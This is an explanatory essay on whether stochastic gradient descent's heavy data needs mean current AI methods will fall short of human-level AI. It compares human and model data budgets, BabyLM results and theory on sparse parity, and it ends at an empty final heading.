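# Whether gradient descent needs too much data to reach human-level AI, and what a false start in the 2020s AI boom would mean

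## What is the argument, and what would count as a false start?

Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A computer starts with more or less random values and corrects them a little at a time using examples, usually by a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD was used to train the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s, and much of the money in the current AI boom is invested in the hope that continuing with this approach will lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some also require that the system learn new things as quickly as a person.

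Models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learn from far more data than people do. Some writers conclude that the method will not reach human-level AI, that the 2020s AI boom will prove to be a false start, and that advanced AI will come later by another route. This argument has several separable steps, and people who seem to agree about it often accept different ones.

### How gradient descent learns

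The smallest useful example is a model with a single weight, w, that predicts y as wx. Its only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, so the right weight is 3. If w starts at 0, the model predicts 0 instead of 6, and the squared error, (wx − y)², is 36.

The gradient is the slope of that squared error as w changes. Its formula is 2x(wx − y), which here comes to 2 × 2 × (0 − 6) = −24. A negative slope means that raising w will lower the error, so SGD raises w, by the slope times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the first two updates are:

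- w = 0 + 0.05 × 24 = 1.2
- w = 1.2 + 0.05 × 14.4 = 1.92

The second slope is gentler because the prediction has improved. Each further pass over the example closes 40% of the remaining distance, so w approaches 3 without reaching it. After ten updates, w is about 2.98.

With only one example, the learner can be fast, since a step size of 0.125 would take w from 0 to 3 in one step. Suppose we add a second example, x = 1, y = 4, which is slightly out of line with the first because real data are noisy. A learner that always fits the latest example exactly jumps to w = 4, where it predicts 8 for the first example instead of 6. Training on the first example again moves it back to w = 3. The best compromise is w = 3.2, and the learner settles near it only by taking small steps over many passes through both examples.

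A language model uses the same weights for many subjects, so a correction that improves a sentence about tax law also shifts weights that the model uses for cookery and French verbs. Developers therefore keep the steps small and average the slope over a random batch of examples. This random sampling is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. As a result, seeing an example once usually changes the model very little.

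Finding the slope for every weight in a network of many layers requires another technique, backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in a 1986 paper. The calculation starts at the final layer and works backwards, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains. Later variants of SGD such as Adam and Muon change how far and in what direction the weights move at each step, but the network still learns by accumulating small corrections.

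### What happens in training, and what happens afterwards

A large language model goes through this process more than once. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, it learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) across a very large body of writing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, discussed this stage with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said its great convenience is that developers don't have to think hard about which data to include, because they include everything.

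In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. In the plain version that Sutskever describes, the model may take thousands of steps to produce an answer, and it learns nothing until the score arrives. That one score is the training signal for every step. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a common RL method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. The model also needs some chance of success from the start, or there would be no good attempts to reinforce, so AI companies pay human experts to supply worked examples in one field after another.

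Then the developer releases the model, and the updates usually stop. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the weights at this point as "frozen in time". The model can still learn in context, which means picking up a new task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Training makes small corrections that add up slowly, but a trained model may pick up a new format from three examples in a prompt. Anyone who claims that AI learns slowly should therefore say which kind of learning they mean.

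They also need to specify what they are measuring. Data efficiency, which many papers call sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little calculation it needs. The one-weight model shows how the two can differ. Ten updates on a single example take about as much arithmetic as one update on each of ten examples, but the second uses ten times the data. A developer who is short of text can use more computation to improve data efficiency, by making more passes over the text or training a bigger network on it. Even data efficiency alone may be too coarse a concept. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* calls it "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities", since learning to drive in a few dozen hours and working out the rule of a visual puzzle may have little in common.

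### The argument, premise by premise

Put at its strongest, the case against SGD runs as follows.

1. People become competent on far less data than AI systems need.
2. The difference comes from gradient-based training. It is not the product of an unfair comparison, and no fixable detail of current systems explains it.
3. Human-level AI needs either that human efficiency or more data than anyone can supply.
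4. So systems trained this way will stop short of human level.
5. Brains show that efficient learning is possible, so the result is delay and not prevention.

Few people dispute that the gap in premise 1 exists. Patel puts it at close to a million to one for language alone, although the figure depends a good deal on what one counts. Even Gwern, who treats the theory that scale drives progress as broadly correct in *LLM Catapult*, lists neural networks' need for so much data among the anomalies the theory doesn't explain.

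The real argument starts with premise 2. The standard reply, made in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, is that people are merely "fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of general training, which a fair comparison would count. By contrast, *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, describes the language-model approach as fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from only millions of tokens. On this view, any system that does so will either have started from a model trained on more data or have used some other technique.

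Premise 2 is also a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that language models are a dead end. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), prominent critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models and the transformer, the network design they run on. The article says LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, the broader practice of training many-layered networks. Deep learning ordinarily uses gradient descent, so a critic can reject ChatGPT and all similar models without objecting to SGD.

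Premise 3 conflates two kinds of data shortage. The first is a shortage of quantity, because people have written only so much text and many skills leave hardly any record. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points to the tacit knowledge involved in AI research itself, and to skills such as running a company for decades, for which the relevant data does not yet exist. It adds that even a leap in data efficiency would not create this data, which suggests that efficiency is not the whole problem. The second is a shortage of novelty. If a job keeps changing, no amount of last year's data will cover next year's cases, and only a fast learner can keep up. More recording and more simulation could ease the first shortage but would help much less with the second.

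It is odd to rest the case on the amount of data alone. In *Will scaling work*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the believer replies that if lack of data is the only obstacle, a bigger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind. The limit would then depend on how much people happened to write down and would have little to do with the learning method.

The conclusion in premise 4 depends on both of the steps before it. If someone can fix gradient training or find enough data, the systems do not stop short of human level. A third possibility is the plan that Patel reports AI companies have, which is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. If that worked, a system that needed too much data would fall short of human level but still lead to a successor that reached it.

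On premise 5, the brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible. Sutskever calls human learning a proof that it can be done, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make it harder to copy. But we can't infer from the brain how long AI will take to learn as efficiently, and guesses among the writers discussed here run from a few years to more than a century.

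### Who holds which parts

Yarrow Bouchard comes closest to defending the whole chain. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) defines general intelligence partly as the ability to learn quickly from little new data, argues that no feasible amount of scaling can make up for its absence, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. The conclusion follows partly from the definition, since a slow learner wouldn't count as AGI whatever jobs it could do. The essay relies more on novelty than on the quantity of data, arguing that nearly every human occupation involves continuous change. On premise 2, it is milder than its title. Bouchard blames deep learning and deep reinforcement learning "in their current state", and allows that new ideas within those approaches might one day solve the problem. Bouchard also doesn't think efficiency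 is the only thing missing. A companion post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists it with five other problems, including long-range planning, learning from video and reliability.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reaches premises 4 and 5 by different reasoning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025), he says that language models are the wrong class of algorithm and will never found and run a large company unaided. He states this as a belief and does not argue for it in the essay. He expects someone to find a much simpler method, and he cites the human cortex as evidence that one exists. His boldest forecast is that training a human-level system from scratch might take something like a single gaming graphics card. Someone could accept the claims about data in premises 1 to 3 and still find this forecast incredible, because a learner that needs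 little data may need a lot of computation to use it.

Patel accepts the gap, rejects the usual excuses for it and thinks that people may be on "a different scaling curve altogether". But he disagrees with the argument about what the gap implies. A human who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. So AI could still be very useful despite the gap. He leaves open whether such systems could also solve the remaining research problems.

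### Weak and strong false starts

A false start here means a boom whose central method yields useful products but does not reach human-level AI, which comes later by a different method. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* used a similar image when it called the claims made for Gato, a general-purpose system from Google DeepMind, at best "a false summit on the right path". Researchers could continue with the same method after a false summit, but after a false start they would have to go back at least part of the way and set out again.

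In the weak form, AI keeps improving and companies keep selling it, but it levels off below human level. Sutskever described almost exactly this to Patel. He said current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", meaning that they will keep improving without becoming what he is after, and that the companies using them could still make stupendous revenue, though perhaps not profits. Marcus, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, likewise wants a paradigm shift without claiming that progress has ended or that AGI is impossible.

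In the strong form, progress and funding both collapse. Bouchard comes close to this, predicting that the gains from scaling are running out and that the valuations of AI companies will crash. But funding could collapse even if progress continued. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *We could hit a wall* (2026), fears contagion across several debt markets if AGI fails to arrive "on expected timelines", which could happen if AGI were merely late. A crash would therefore be poor evidence that gradient descent had failed. Rising revenue is also poor evidence that it will succeed, since revenue would also rise in the weak form.

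Some outcomes would be hard to classify. If the eventual method is a new kind of network that still learns by small gradient steps, the false start was language models, not SGD. If today's systems discover their own replacement within a year or two, the method will have changed, but hardly anyone will notice a delay.

Symbolic AI is a fairly clear historical case of a false start, while neural networks are a confusing one. Symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating knowledge, was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the late 1980s. According to *What is deep learning*, in Deep Learning with Python, most experts long believed that enough such rules would produce human-level AI, and the approach was most popular during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. The perceptron, an early neural network, was praised as a first step towards human-level machine intelligence.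 But by the 1980s, according to MIT Technology Review, the field had firmly decided that neural networks were a dead end, so in 1985 they would have looked like the false start instead of symbolic AI.

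## How much more data do machines use than people?

### Counting words

The usual comparison is between the number of words a person hears and reads while growing up and the number a language model trains on. Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13.

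Both figures may be too high. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bigger is not always better* that American children have heard fewer than 100 million words when adolescence begins. They rely on measurements by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who found that small children hear adults speak a few million words a year. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard only tens of millions.

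Developers of open models often publish how much data they train on. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. BabyLM's example is Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, which trained on 1.4 trillion.

| Training text | Person's words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion | 100 million (age 13) | 14,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 14.8 trillion | 200 million (adult) | 74,000 |
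| Qwen 3, 36 trillion | 200 million (adult) | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 40 trillion | 100 million (age 13) | 400,000 |
| A model at 200 trillion | 200 million (adult) | 1,000,000 |

Patel says that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and with 200 million words on the human side he needs 200 trillion tokens to reach his ratio of close to a million. A model at the bottom of his range, with 10 trillion, gives a ratio of 50,000. One can also approach a million from the other direction, since 36 trillion tokens is 900,000 times the experience of a child who has heard 40 million words. (Strictly, 36 trillion tokens is about 27 trillion words, which would lower the 180,000 in the table to 135,000. Nobody's argument turns on that.)

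These ratios reflect how much text developers used, which may be more than the networks needed, so they don't measure data efficiency. The amount of training text grew about 25-fold between Chinchilla and Qwen 3 because developers had more text to use, and hardly anyone would say that networks became 25 times worse at learning.

The person and the model also end up at different levels. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the usual training sets include text in dozens of languages, and that 17% of Llama 3's was computer code. No teenager knows all that, so the comparison is partly unfair to the model. But Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children and still do worse than people on many tests.

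### StarCraft and driving

AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, reached the Grandmaster league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 human games, or roughly 18 years of play at about ten minutes a game. AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard gives 60,000 years of self-play, but the settings in DeepMind's paper, which doesn't state a total, imply about 13,300 years. Twelve training set-ups ran side by side for 44 days, and each generated about 25,000 new game steps a second, with an average step covering 0.369 seconds of game time.

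Bouchard compares the 60,000 years with the playing time of a deliberately absurd human who plays sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. That is 23 years of practice, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. With 13,300 years, the ratio falls to about 580. For a more believable professional with, say, 10,000 hours of play, the same 13,300 years give a ratio of nearly 12,000.

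The human player has a head start because they already know what an army and a retreat are. AlphaStar's years are also a total for the whole group of set-ups, so each accounts for only about 1,100 of them. Self-play generates data by computation, so nobody had to collect the 13,300 years of StarCraft. A company could not practically obtain that many years of surgery.

Bouchard also discusses what happened after training. Some leading players have conjectured that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because there are so few Grandmasters that the same people kept meeting it and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. The evidence is anecdotal, but no head start explains why the players kept learning and AlphaStar didn't.

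The driving comparison depends even more on what one counts. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, over 300,000 times as far.

Patel accepts that the teenager's first sixteen years should count as well, since the teenager spent them learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. He says a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) remains. Tesla's miles give a gap that large, but Waymo's road miles don't. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's road miles, again at 30 miles an hour, take 6.7 million hours, about 70 times as many. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed takes about 3,600 times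 the teenager's waking hours. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio to at least several hundred.

Road miles are a poor measure of training data, because many of them are uneventful and self-driving cars drove many of them after they could already drive well. The cars are also held to a higher standard than people learning to drive. A company would soon lose its licence if its cars drove only as well as a learner with twenty hours of practice.

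Byrnes has a good answer to the objection that the teenager has a lifetime of other experience. He proposes giving an existing general-purpose learning algorithm eighteen years' worth of video, games and books, followed by thirty hours in a car. He doesn't believe any known algorithm could then drive, and if one could, the car companies would have had a far easier job. This is the right comparison, but nobody has run the experiment at full scale, so his conclusion remains a judgement.

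### What a child sees and hears

The gap may disappear or even reverse if we count everything that reaches a child's senses, not just words. LeCun made the best-known estimate in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He assumed that 2 million optic-nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, which gives about 1.15 million gigabytes. That is about 57 times as much data as a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which takes up 20,000 gigabytes at 2 bytes per token.

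LeCun's rate per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits a second for each of the million fibres, where LeCun assumed 80. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second may add about a fifth to the total instead of doubling it. At 12 million bits a second, a child awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes. This is still about 15 times as much as a 40-trillion-token training set, which holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at about 4 bits of real information per token.

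Patel thinks that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is worth only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would still have had at least tens of times more data. The retinal estimate is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens, more than 600 times his highest figure. It works out to about 3 million tokens for each waking second, compared with at most a few thousand in Patel's. Most of the disagreement must be about how to count repetition, since an hour in the same kitchen produces an enormous number of nerve signals but little new information. Patel doesn't show how he reached his figure, and the retinal one makes no allowance for how little changes from one minute to the next, so neither is a good measure of how much a child could learn from looking.

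The better reply is Patel's observation that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes extends this to deafblind people and adds, citing the figure from memory, that vision supplies over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. We don't see the huge disadvantage in people blind from birth that we should expect if visual data were what made people such good learners.

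This is strong evidence against vision as the explanation, but weaker evidence against sensory experience in general. Losing 99% of 600 trillion tokens still leaves 6 trillion, and a deafblind child handles objects, moves about and gets responses from other people. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. He cites no source, and the claim seems doubtful for a deaf child whose parents sign fluently, since that child is surrounded by language all day.

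### What evolution supplied

Another objection is that people start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts with random numbers. On this view evolution was our pre-training, and a fair count of the data people use would include it.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which is the size of a text file that stores each base pair as a letter and is about four times too large. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it has four possible values. That comes to 750 megabytes, close to the 700 megabytes given in *AI Learning Efficiency*. The smaller figure helps Patel's argument. He puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters, and at one byte per parameter such a model would be more than 6,000 times the size of the genome. Even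 a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, needs about 12 gigabytes of memory according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, which is about sixteen times the size of the genome. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it can't contain any particular language, because a baby will learn whichever one it hears.

So people don't inherit anything like a trained model's weights. They could still inherit something short and valuable, such as a good learning procedure or a set of innate drives, and we can't tell from the size of the genome how many lives and deaths it took evolution to find it. But if we count that search toward the human total, we should also count seventy years of researchers trying out network designs toward the machine total.

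Patel's second reply, which doesn't depend on the genome, is that pre-trained models still need more data than an educated adult to learn a new skill. By his account, the worked examples that AI companies buy for each new skill come from at least hundreds of experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language. If the trillions of tokens in pre-training were only a way of catching up with evolution, a pre-trained model should need about as little data for its next skill as that person does.

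Prior knowledge matters a great deal, wherever it comes from. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much it matters in a simple platform game, in which a player climbs ladders and avoids monsters to reach a goal. They redrew the game to make familiar things look unfamiliar. In some versions they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, or covered the background in a texture that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. In others they made things with the same function look different, or turned the whole game on its side.

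Most of these changes slowed people considerably on their own. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, people's finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Hiding what the objects were barely affected a reinforcement-learning program playing a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders. The program did get slower when similar things stopped looking similar.

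How fast a person learns a new game therefore depends partly on what they already know, and here that knowledge made people at least ten times faster. The real effect could be larger, because even in the hardest version people could see shapes, find their way around a space and expect objects to persist. But a factor of ten is far less than 180,000. The experiment also can't separate what the players were born with from what they had learned, and only the inherited part would support the claim about evolution.

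### Training a model on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, avoids most of these accounting problems by capping the amount of training text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply a suitable collection, which in 2025 consisted of transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversations.

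BLiMP, the test that comes closest to measuring grammar, presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE is a set of comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants give their models some extra training on each task.

ELC-BERT, the winner of the first round, scored 85% on BLiMP and 78% on GLUE. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of words, scored 84% on both. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best model scored only a few percentage points below humans on BLiMP. Even the Strict-Small version of ELC-BERT, trained on a tenth of the text, scored 80% on BLiMP.

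Warstadt and colleagues write of the same round that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners did have a higher combined score, 74% against 71%, but the difference comes mostly from one test, which checks whether a model generalises from grammatical features or from superficial ones such as sentence length. Nobody has given that test to people. On GLUE, Llama 2 was six points ahead, even though it had only examples in its prompt and not the extra training that the small models received.

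ELC-BERT's designers also made over 450 passes through their 100 million words. Counting repeats, that is 45 billion words, over 200 times Patel's figure for a person by adulthood. Wilcox and colleagues retrained the model with 20 passes and found that its scores dropped only slightly, so that much repetition wasn't essential to the result. The organisers still thought it implausible as an account of how children learn, and since 2025 they have allowed only ten passes.

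Progress under the new rule has been slow. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained the previous year's winning design within the limit and used it as a baseline. In the Strict track, the best version of the baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry reached 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, an entry beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but they fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE.

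*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, February 2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps both English tracks and adds one for English, Dutch and Chinese. The best English BLiMP score posted in the Strict track by early May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). This is lower than in 2023, possibly in part because of the limit on repetition.

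*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results for Strict-Small. Its model led the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026 with an overall score of 42.25. The overall score means little because it averages nine tests with different scales, but some of the individual scores are easier to interpret. Among the leading models the paper lists, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores on a test of everyday physical common sense ranged from 36.1 to 40.7, where guessing gives 37.5. Scores on a test of tracking objects as someone moves them around ranged from 16.6 to 29.4. The 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 20.

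A network trained by gradient descent can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The ratios in the table above are misleading for this part of language, since most of those trillions of tokens go towards learning other things. Networks trained on so few words lag behind people in knowing how the physical world works, following what is going on, and conversation. Askari and colleagues (2025), cited by Charpentier and colleagues, tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by being irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children's abilities.

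A child has an advantage in some of this from having watched people put keys in drawers. The contest has tried to supply a little of that experience by letting entrants train models on captioned pictures. In 2023 the models in the track that allowed non-text data did worse overall than those in Strict-Small, and in 2025 the only entry in the picture track failed to beat the baselines. These results are weak evidence against the sensory explanation, because a captioned photograph conveys much less than a child experiences, and the organisers suspect that the way they supplied the images held the models back.

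Charpentier and colleagues found that the small models also could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt, an ability that makes large models look quick to learn. They had hoped to use a few such examples instead of the extra training on GLUE. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the internal mechanism behind this in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least twelve times as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has heard or read.

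## Is gradient descent the cause of the gap?

The BabyLM models, trained by gradient descent on about as many words as a child hears, learned a good deal of grammar but were poor at keeping track of objects. If the same method seems data-efficient for one skill but not for the other, the method alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

People also use "SGD" as shorthand for everything about how developers train a network. At least five things come under the name, and a developer can change any of them and leave the others alone:

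- the update rule, which turns an error into changes in the weights
- the architecture, meaning how many units the network has and how they connect
- the training objective, which defines what counts as an error
- the order of the data, which developers usually randomise
- the prior, meaning whatever the starting weights already contain

Changing the update rule has made little difference so far. Researchers have tried for over a decade to beat Adam, yet developers still use it widely for the largest models. Muon improves on it, but by far less than a thousandfold. All these rules follow the slope of the same error, though, so we can infer little from their similar results about a rule of a different kind. Architecture clearly matters too. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, improve along different curves as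 they grow, although gradient descent trains both.

### Fifty switches and a light bulb

Much of the theory about which problems are hard for gradient descent concerns a puzzle called sparse parity. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe it as a light bulb with n switches, only k of which affect the bulb. Flipping any one of those k switches turns the bulb on if it was off, and off if it was on. The learner is given random settings of all the switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k switches matter.

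With 50 switches of which 3 matter, there are 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible answers. A wrong answer predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong answers. An average of 0.6 wrong answers are left after 15 examples, and only 0.02 after 20. So 15 to 20 examples contain enough information to solve the puzzle. A computer that tests every possible answer against 20 examples needs at most 392,000 checks, which takes a fraction of a second.

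Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and this puzzle has almost none. A guess with two of the three switches right predicts the bulb no better than a guess with none right, so the error doesn't show whether a guess is getting closer. But *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that a variety of networks learn the puzzle anyway. The networks' error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

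The reason is that the slopes for the relevant switches differ very slightly from the others, even at the start. In a simple network that Barak and colleagues analyse, with n switches of which k matter, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a difference of size g through random noise requires averaging over about 1/g² examples, or n^(k−1) here. With 50 switches and 3 that matter, g is about 1/50, so the network needs about 2,500 examples, ignoring constants.

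Barak and colleagues' proof requires k to be even. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves the same n^(k−1) scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for odd and even k, as long as k is not too large compared with the square root of n. The proof uses sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction the slope indicates and ignores slopes that are too small. Sign SGD resembles Adam when the steps are small. The network trains on each example only once.

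Single-pass gradient descent therefore uses over a hundred times as much data as the puzzle requires, and the ratio grows quickly with k. If 6 of the 50 switches matter, there are about 16 million possible answers, and 30 examples are nearly always enough to pick out the right one. Single-pass gradient descent would use over 300 million examples, according to the n^(k−1) formula.

### What the lower bounds allow

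There is also a lower bound for statistical query learners, which receive slightly noisy averages over the data instead of individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches works much like this, because each gradient is an average over the batch. Any statistical query learner needs on the order of n^k queries to solve sparse parity, or about 125,000 for the bulb.

Those are queries, not examples. Each example gives a slope for each of the 50 weights feeding a neuron, so 2,500 examples give about 125,000 slopes per neuron. Kou and colleagues match the bound if each slope counts as a query.

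Edelman and colleagues turn the bound into a trade-off. Roughly, if we multiply the numbers of weights, updates and examples together and divide by the probability of success, the result has to exceed half the number of possible answers. For the bulb, the threshold is 9,800. A network with 100 weights passes that in 100 updates, before we count the examples. So the bound doesn't rule out gradient descent learning the bulb from 20 examples. A developer can meet the bound with a larger network, longer training, more data or more failed attempts.

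The 2,500 figure assumes that the network sees each example once, but developers can reuse examples. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same set of far fewer than n^k examples, some still solved the puzzle. These networks first memorised the examples and only much later began to get new ones right, a pattern called grokking.

Edelman and colleagues then trained about 200,000 networks, with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded with less data. The explanation they offer is that some neurons start out lucky. Suppose each neuron starts with weights for only 10 of the 50 switches. About one neuron in 163 will include all three that matter. That neuron only has to pick them out from 10 switches, which by the same formula takes about 10² = 100 examples instead of 2,500. A network of 1,000 neurons would have about six like it. (Edelman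 and colleagues prove a version of this for even k, with extra factors that make the real numbers larger.)

Reusing data can also change what a network can learn. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a single neuron to find a hidden direction in data with 5,000 dimensions. The neuron began to find the direction when it used one batch of 15,000 examples twice, but learned nothing when it got a fresh batch at every step, even though it saw more data that way. The first step makes the weights depend on those particular examples, so on the second pass the slope picks up a pattern that new examples wouldn't reveal. For some symmetrical patterns, neither method made progress within a few steps. The paper's theorem also assumes inputs that follow a bell curve, so it doesn't directly cover the switches.

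These methods use less data but more computation, and exhaustive search is the extreme case. According to Kou and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of examples to roughly n, but only with a network whose width grows exponentially with n. For 50 switches, a width of e⁵⁰ would be about 5 × 10²¹ neurons. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every possible computer program, needs very little data unless the pattern is very complicated, but it needs infinite computation.

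### Can gradient descent imitate a better learner?

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a result in the opposite direction. A network trained by SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, to nearly the same accuracy. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time and the number of examples it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

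The designer chooses the network and its starting weights so that training runs the other algorithm. This requires knowing which algorithm to imitate, but not the answer to the particular problem. SGD then processes one example at a time, and its updates carry out the algorithm's steps. The method tolerates some noise in the slopes, but it fails if each update averages over a large enough batch, because averaging loses the detail the imitation depends on.

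So no theorem can show that SGD is incapable of efficient learning unless it adds assumptions, such as random starting weights or large batches. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to imitate an algorithm with SGD rather than run the original. Their definition of efficiency is also too coarse for the question here. For the bulb, 20 examples and 2,500 both count as efficient, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that the imitation will need as few examples as the original.

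It is mainly relevant to the prior. SGD has to discover everything from the examples when the starting weights are random, but with the right starting weights, the same updates can carry out a completely different way of learning. Pre-training seems to do some of this by accident, since its slow learning produces a model that can learn faster in context. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model learns in context by running something like gradient descent internally, though other researchers dispute that explanation.

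### Curiosity and other innate rewards

The bulb puzzle shows that gradient descent can waste data, but it doesn't explain why people need so little. People are very bad at the puzzle too, and someone who looked at 20 rows of 50 switch settings would make no progress without a computer. So we can't assume that people need less data because they have a better update rule.

A person with access to the actual switches would do much better. They would flip one switch at a time, watch the bulb, and know the answer after 50 flips. This takes hardly any calculation, because they can choose examples that are each informative. A language model can't choose its examples during pre-training. Reinforcement learning gives it some choice, since its own attempts become its training data, but something in training still has to lead it to try informative actions.

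The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution supplies those reasons. On his account, the genome specifies reward functions, such as hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity, that direct what a person learns over a lifetime. This would be a difference in the training objective, and it would be compact enough to fit in the genome.

The best evidence that such rewards help comes from video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, so a program that learns only from the score gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's Agent57 also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it became the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames to do so, according to Kapturowski and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind.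 At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years of continuous play. The curiosity rewards helped the program get past the games where it had been stuck, but it still learned far more slowly than a person.

Curiosity may be simple enough for a programmer to write down. The social drives that make a baby attend to faces and voices are probably harder, since evolution shaped them and nobody has a full description of them. Byrnes has written a lot about designing reward functions, but he doesn't think reward functions explain much of the gap.

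### Does the brain use a better rule?

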